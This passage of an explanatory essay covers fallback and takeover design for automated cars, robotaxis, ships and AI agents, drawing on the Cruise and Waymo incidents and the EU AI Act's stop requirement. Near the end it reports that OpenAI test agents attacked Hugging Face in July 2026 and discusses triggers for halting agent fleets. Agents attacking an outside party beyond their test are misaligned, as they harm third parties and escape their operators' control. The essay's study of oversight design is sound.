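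Regulation 157 relies heavily on fixed figures such as the ten-second wait. The new rules depend more on the manufacturer's own safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough) and on monitoring cars in use, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026). This approach could allow the adaptive time budgets that Liang and colleagues favour. It also makes regulators' work harder, because judging a manufacturer's prediction of how long drivers will need takes more data and expertise than checking whether a car waited ten seconds.

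### Takeovers without a request

Regulation 157 can specify a warning because the car has to detect its own limits. A Level 2 car often doesn't detect them, so the driver has to take over without a warning. The largest published collection of cases in which this went wrong comes from NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot, which ran from August 2021 to April 2024.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path, and 14 people died. For 109 of these crashes, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard.

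| How long the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In more than half of the crashes, the driver had at least five seconds to respond. People in experiments need 2.72 seconds on average, but they have an alert to respond to. In 82 per cent of the 135 incidents where investigators could study the driver's response, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. In 78 per cent, the driver did not steer or steered less than a second before impact. Most of these drivers seem not to have noticed the hazard in the time available, so a better choice between braking and steering would not have helped them.

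Investigators had detailed data for 11 of the 16 crashes between cars using Autopilot and emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. All 11 drivers had their hands on the wheel before impact, yet none took evasive action between five and two seconds before it. Nine received no alert to pay attention until the last minute before the crash, if they received one at all, because Autopilot checked whether drivers had their hands on the wheel, and they did. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact, leaving even an attentive driver almost no time to respond.

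NHTSA's data come from crashes, so they leave out every driver who noticed the hazard and braked in time. They can't show how often supervision fails, or whether Autopilot is more dangerous than driving without it. Tesla also doesn't learn of every crash. It mostly receives data when an airbag or similar device goes off, and airbags deploy in only about 18 per cent of the crashes that the American police report. The data are much better evidence of how supervision fails than of how often it fails, because drivers so consistently reacted late or not at all.

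In December 2023 Tesla recalled all its cars with Autopilot to strengthen the controls that keep drivers engaged. When NHTSA closed its investigation of Autopilot, it described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. It identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. If misuse is foreseeable, designers can't depend on the driver's attention as a safeguard.

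Some drivers took over without realising it. In 55 of the 446 crashes that NHTSA analysed in most detail, the driver seems to have turned the wheel enough to switch off the automatic steering while the automatic speed control stayed on. Nobody was then steering, and 43 of these cars crashed within five seconds. Autopilot resisted drivers who tried to steer and switched off its steering if they persisted, which NHTSA thought could discourage them from taking part in the driving. Other manufacturers' systems let the driver steer for a moment and then resumed steering.

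Regulation 157 guards against this kind of accidental takeover in Level 3 cars. The driver must take a deliberate action to switch the system off, and the car must notify the driver that it is off. After that, the car may not continue to control only its speed or only its steering automatically.

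## Robotaxis, ships and AI agents: stopping as the fallback

A Level 3 car whose driver doesn't respond brings itself to a controlled stop. A robotaxi has no driver, so when its software can't handle a situation, it usually stops and waits for advice from someone in a distant office. Stopping is a single action that works whatever has gone wrong, and a stopped car can't run anyone over. But how safe stopping is depends on where the machine stops and who can get it moving again.

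### The Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal when oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her in front of an empty robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her too and stopped. It then pulled towards the side of the road with her underneath it.

Cruise commissioned two investigations, one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one from the engineering consultancy Exponent. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, combined their timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024).

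| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 2.9 before | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| 0.78 before | She enters the robotaxi's lane, about 21 feet ahead; braking now would have avoided her |
| 0.25 before | The robotaxi's software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software records a side impact |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi comes to a stop |
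| 1.83 | It starts to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect and see that the car is already moving |
| 5.8 | The software detects a slipping wheel and begins to slow the car |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

The first stop lasted about a twentieth of a second. The car then dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph, and it might have gone on for 100 feet if her body had not made a wheel slip.

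Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains why the car moved. After a collision, the software chose between pulling over and staying put according to who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. It mistook this collision for a side impact, so it chose to pull over. Cruise later published a summary of Exponent's findings, which identified a map error as a smaller cause. Because of the error, the software did not recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane and had nowhere useful to pull over to.

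The response therefore depended on a diagnosis that the software had to make when the sensors were least able to support it. The woman was so close to the bumper that the car's body hid much of her from the laser sensors, and the software had stopped tracking her as a pedestrian. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software never identified them. Exponent accepted that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without looking.

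The car could have stayed where it was without diagnosing what had happened. Suppose, with invented figures, that a car blocking a lane after a collision causes a loss of 1 and a car dragging a trapped person causes a loss of 1,000. Pulling over is then the better choice only if the chance that somebody is under the car is below about one in 1,000. Cruise estimated that a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, might recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. That rate includes all the miles driven without a collision, but the software had to choose after one had happened. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the agency's investigation, lists five collisions between Cruise cars and pedestrians. If this collision was one of them, at least one in five left a person under the car. Five cases are too few to give a reliable rate, but the true rate is very unlikely to be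 below one in 1,000.

Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote staff after any collision before it moves. In this case, the staff connected within five seconds of the impact, so the wait would have been short, although their video lagged slightly and they would have needed time to understand it. He also points out that engineers call any stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash a "minimal risk condition", and that such a stop does not guarantee the lowest risk.

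The remote staff, contractors in Arizona, saw and heard enough to know that the car had hit a person, but Koopman found no sign that they or Cruise called the emergency services. A bystander called about two minutes after the collision. When rescuers arrived, they used the car's communication link to ask the remote staff not to move it. Cruise's crisis team in San Francisco first classed the collision as minor and took more than six hours to establish clearly that the car had dragged the woman.

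Cruise recalled 950 units and changed the software so that a car in the same circumstances would stay still. It had left the robotaxi business by the time NHTSA closed the case in January 2025. A Waymo robotaxi later handled a collision in the simpler way. The NTSB reports that it hit a student at low speed in Santa Monica, California, and stopped in its lane. A remote agent called 911 before directing the car to the kerb. The student had minor injuries.

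Cruise had a reason to want its cars out of the way. That summer, its stalled robotaxis had blocked San Francisco streets and fire crews, and the city had complained loudly. Koopman suspects that this pressure influenced the design. Stopping causes problems for everyone else on the road, and those problems were severe in San Francisco two years later, when many cars stopped at once.

### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

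On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo was running robotaxis across the city. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as human drivers are supposed to, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote agent before crossing.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. The outage also caused a spike in requests for confirmation, and the agents fell behind. According to The Voice of San Francisco, most cars kept driving early in the blackout, but the requests built up through the evening. Each car stopped while it waited for an answer, often in a traffic lane.

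SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a summary of a city hearing in March 2026, reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. Waymo had about 3,000 cars nationwide two months later, so the figure may include some cars more than once. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that the stalls lasted two minutes or more. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one that had caused the blackout. Waymo's roadside staff and tow trucks had to retrieve about 60 cars, and police officers or firefighters moved two more.

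A small increase in demand can produce a large backlog, even when each car's request is reasonable. As an invented example, suppose that 20 agents are free to help cars in one city and each request takes 30 seconds, so they can answer 40 requests a minute. If the cars send 35 a minute, hardly anyone waits. If they send 60, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are standing still, and the last to join the queue will wait 15 minutes for an answer.

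The usual case for stopping is based on a single car. A robotaxi that waits at a dark junction for ten seconds is a minor nuisance, but a power cut gives every car in the area the same reason to stop, and the stopped cars then obstruct one another. A post from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society remarked on pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Clearing them might mean moving particular cars in a particular order, which is hard if remote staff deal with each car separately. Under the decision rule at the start, the chance that the fallback is dangerous is normally low, but the power cut made it high that evening.

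Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed, and called the episode an "operational management failure". That seems right, because a person watching the whole fleet could have seen the queue lengthen and taken cars off the road before the agents were overwhelmed. Waymo eventually suspended its service and directed the cars to pull over and park, but the city had to push for it. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the mayor, Daniel Lurie, said he had phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to come off the road immediately.

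San Francisco dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency services, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. A California law passed in 2024 required that, from July 2026, such hotlines connect callers to a person within 30 seconds.

Waymo can now alert its whole fleet to a regional outage, so that cars cross junctions where the traffic lights are out without contacting anyone, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). The company also said it had improved staffing for large incidents and set up a way to handle the most urgent problems first. It would not tell the hearing how many agents it had added, how many it has per car or how long stalled cars had blocked traffic, so outsiders can't judge whether another surge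 of requests from cars would overwhelm it.

Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution, so the change also carries a risk. A car that no longer sends a request must judge the junction correctly without an agent's help. The 7,000 crossings suggest that the cars usually do, although Waymo has not published how many of those crossings an agent had confirmed.

### What remote staff can do

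A remote agent's job at Waymo is closer to answering questions than to driving. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that agents do not watch the cars continuously. When a car sends a question, an agent replies, and the car's software may use or reject the advice. About 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time, or one for every 43 cars. According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), only a specialist team in the United States that deals with crashes and emergencies can move a stopped car.

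Other companies give their staff different powers. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a critical report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on letters from seven firms, found that Tesla's remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 mph. All seven firms refused to disclose how often their cars need help. Several said that a car that loses its connection will stop, usually at the side of the road. A lost connection therefore doesn't leave the car out of control, provided the car can find a safe place to stop unaided.

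The senator's office was particularly worried about transmission delays. Waymo's median one-way delay is 150 milliseconds to its American offices and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. These delays could matter to somebody steering a moving car, since a car at 25 mph travels nine feet in 250 milliseconds. They matter much less to somebody answering a query from a stopped car.

Wrong answers are a bigger problem. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, an empty Waymo robotaxi stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent an agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car then drove past the bus, as did five other vehicles. Nobody was hurt. A month earlier, Waymo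 had announced a recall to update the software of 3,067 cars after reports of its robotaxis passing school buses.

All seven companies had assured the senator that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but this car followed it. In the report, the senator asks whether a slow connection or an agent without an American driving licence was to blame. Neither seems likely, because the car and the bus were both stationary and the agent was in Michigan.

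The car had already stopped safely when it sent its question. The mistaken "no" sent it past a bus that children were boarding, whereas a mistaken "yes" would have meant only a short wait. One hurried answer should therefore be enough to keep a car stopped, but not to release it. Waymo could require a second agent to agree before the car moves, or have the car stay stopped while its cameras still show the stop arms. Either check would lengthen the queue in a power cut, so it would have to be limited to questions where a wrong answer could kill someone.

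### A ship that chooses a short manoeuvre

Unlike a car with its brakes on, a boat with its engine off drifts with the wind and current, so it has to keep using its thrusters to stay in one place. That place may also be a bad one, for instance next to a burning boat.

Remote operators on shore need time to take over. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment with highly automated inland vessels in which takeovers could be expected to last more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios. In a survey on conventional merchant ships, the estimated time was minutes, partly because the officer may have to walk to the controls. Another study found that operators did worse when supervising three vessels than when supervising one, and that their performance also depended on whether they had 20 or 60 seconds to respond.

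The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, has been drafting a non-mandatory code for automated ships that addresses this gap. Under the draft, a ship must detect when it has left the conditions it was designed for, enter a predefined fallback state and alert its operator. The operator must be able to override the system at any time, and the system may not change the voyage plan without approval. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) gives May 2026 as the scheduled adoption date.

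Christensen and colleagues built a fallback to fit these rules. It uses a vision-language model, an AI model that can interpret a picture and answer questions about it in words. Ordinary collision-avoidance software works with positions and speeds. It can keep a boat clear of a buoy, but it doesn't know that a certain flag means there are divers in the water. The system works in four steps:

1. A fast monitor compares the camera picture with what the vessel has met before, and raises an alert if the scene is unusual.
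2. Software finds the open water in the picture, draws a set of short paths across it and removes any without enough clearance.
3. The vision-language model looks at the picture with the remaining paths numbered on it, and picks one cautious path or tells the vessel to hold its position.
4. The vessel carries out that choice until the alert clears or the operator moves a joystick, which overrides the system immediately.

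The researchers tested the model on 40 harbour scenes and compared its choices with those of people who had marked which paths were acceptable and which was best. Its choices matched theirs more often than those produced by simple rules such as holding course or heading for the most open water. In scenes with a fire, it also took the vessel further from the danger. Models that answered in under ten seconds did almost as well on scene understanding as slower, more advanced ones. In a trial on the water, the whole sequence worked, from the alert through the manoeuvre to an operator taking over with the joystick. The team also ran a handover study to help develop the display, but it had only five operators, too few to measure how much faster or better they took over.

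Waiting ten seconds for the model to answer is often acceptable in a harbour, though it would be a long time in a car. A boat moving at 5 knots covers about 26 metres in those ten seconds, and another 51 if the operator then needs 20 seconds to take over. It covers less if it slows down as soon as the monitor raises the alert.

The design still requires a diagnosis, because the model has to work out what the scene means. Every option is short, stays on open water and leaves the operator free to do something else, which limits the damage from a mistake. Cruise's software, by contrast, could respond to a wrong diagnosis by driving off with a person under the car. The protection is incomplete because the software that checks the paths has the same blind spot as ordinary collision avoidance. A path that looks clear may run over a diver, and if the model misses the dive flag, nothing else in the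 system will catch the error. The tests also used only a camera, which is of little use in fog. Forty scenes and a successful trial are good evidence that the idea can work, but they provide little evidence of how often it would fail.

### The stop button in the EU AI Act

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task in many steps, for example by writing and running code, sending messages or changing records. It has no momentum, so it might seem easier to stop than a robotaxi or a ship.

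Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people overseeing "high-risk" systems, such as those that select job applicants or help run critical infrastructure, be able to interrupt them with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. They must also be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and guard against trusting it too readily. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices, and 2 December 2027 for other high-risk systems.

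The article sets no time limit for the halt and doesn't specify what should trigger it. It also leaves the designer to decide what a safe state is, and for an agent that can be difficult. Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 customer records from an old database to a new one, deleting each original as it goes. If somebody stops it after 4,000, neither database is complete, and a program that relies on either will give wrong answers. An agent that has sent a payment but not yet recorded it may pay again when it restarts.

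An operator can stop an agent in several ways, and each leaves something running or unfinished.

| What the operator does | What it stops | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses the model | New decisions | Commands already sent, scheduled jobs, other agents it has started |
| Withdraws its passwords and access keys | New logins | Sessions that are already open |
| Cuts its network connection | Traffic in and out | Programs running on either side of the cut |
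| Shuts down its machines | Everything on those machines | Jobs running elsewhere, half-written files |

Shutting down the machines can also destroy evidence that investigators need to find out what the agent did. Many of these problems have to be solved before anyone needs to stop the agent. Database designers have long grouped related changes so that either all of them take effect or none do, and an agent that works this way can stop between groups without leaving related changes half-finished. Its operators also need a current list of everything it has started, because otherwise they might stop the agent but miss others it launched.

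### When many agents act at once

The other difficulty is that a person may take too long to stop the agents. Suppose 100 agents each take one action every two seconds, and one action in 1,000 can't be undone. In the minute that a supervisor might need to notice a problem and decide to stop them, the agents take 3,000 actions, including about three that can't be undone. An automatic trigger that stops the agents within a second allows at most 50 actions, and usually all of them can be undone.

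Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was putting through a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, a week after the attack, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out and moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

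METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its own investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. A person who spent ten seconds on each message or file would need eight days, working around the clock, to read them all. Software can search such a record quickly, but somebody has to decide beforehand what to search for.

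A better stop button would not have shortened that week by much, because OpenAI didn't yet know that its agents were causing the damage. The company that could see the damage had no control over the agents. Similarly, during the power cut, San Francisco's dispatchers could see which cars were in the way but had to wait on the phone for somebody who could move them.

So the trigger needs to be something the agents' operator can observe without understanding what the agents are trying to do, such as contact with a computer outside an approved list or spending above a fixed limit. The operator can check these against a list or a number, as a Cirrus pilot checks altitude when deciding whether to pull the parachute. Software can apply such limits to every agent at once, whereas a rule such as "stop if the agents are behaving suspiciously" requires somebody to read the agents' messages first.

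If an engineer on night duty has to wake a manager before stopping an expensive run, there is less time left to act. It makes sense to let anyone on duty stop the agents but leave the decision to restart them to someone more senior, because a needless stop usually does less harm than a needless delay. A similar division appears in the safety requirements for robots that *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) collects from standards and research. In one of its scenarios, a failing robot puts itself into a safe mode or alerts its human colleague, and in another, a person authorises restarts after failures. Outsiders also need a way to alert someone who can act on their warning.

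### The case for graded responses

Operators who stop everything at the first sign of trouble will often stop for false alarms. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent tasks a day, one of them harmful, and uses a trigger that catches the harmful task but also fires on 1 per cent of the others. That is about 100 false alarms for each real one. If each takes 15 minutes to review, the reviews add up to 25 hours of work a day. Staff will soon start approving restarts without checking, much as pilots who have landed safely from many unstable approaches stop taking the limits seriously.

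Needless stops can be dangerous. In August 2024 Cruise recalled 1,194 units because the software could brake unexpectedly when a car or cyclist approached from behind, according to *Software may cause unexpected braking* (2024). Stopping an AI agent that controls a building's cooling or a hospital's bed bookings could do more harm than letting it finish.

The alternative is to match the response to the evidence. An operator might first slow an agent down or limit it to reading data. With stronger evidence, the operator would pause that agent, and only with the strongest would they shut down the whole group. In the example above, a second automatic check that cleared nine out of ten false alarms would cut the reviewing to under three hours a day. It would also sometimes clear a harmful task, and the company would have to decide how many of these mistakes it could accept.

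This is a good argument for milder first steps, but each extra level of response adds a branch to the procedure, and a person or the software has to choose which branch to follow. Cruise's software had graded responses and chose the wrong one because it had misclassified the collision.

A graded response is safer if the first step doesn't depend on judging how serious the problem is. Any trigger could immediately stop the agent from making changes that are hard to reverse, such as deleting files or sending money, while letting it continue harmless work. If nobody reviewed the case within a set time, the system would pause the agent completely. This gives the supervisor time to find out what happened, and the agent still stops if the supervisor is asleep or busy with another alarm.

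When people depend on something an agent runs, the designer also has to provide a replacement before the pause takes effect. A cooling system could go back to a fixed setting, and a hospital could return to booking beds by hand if its staff still know how.
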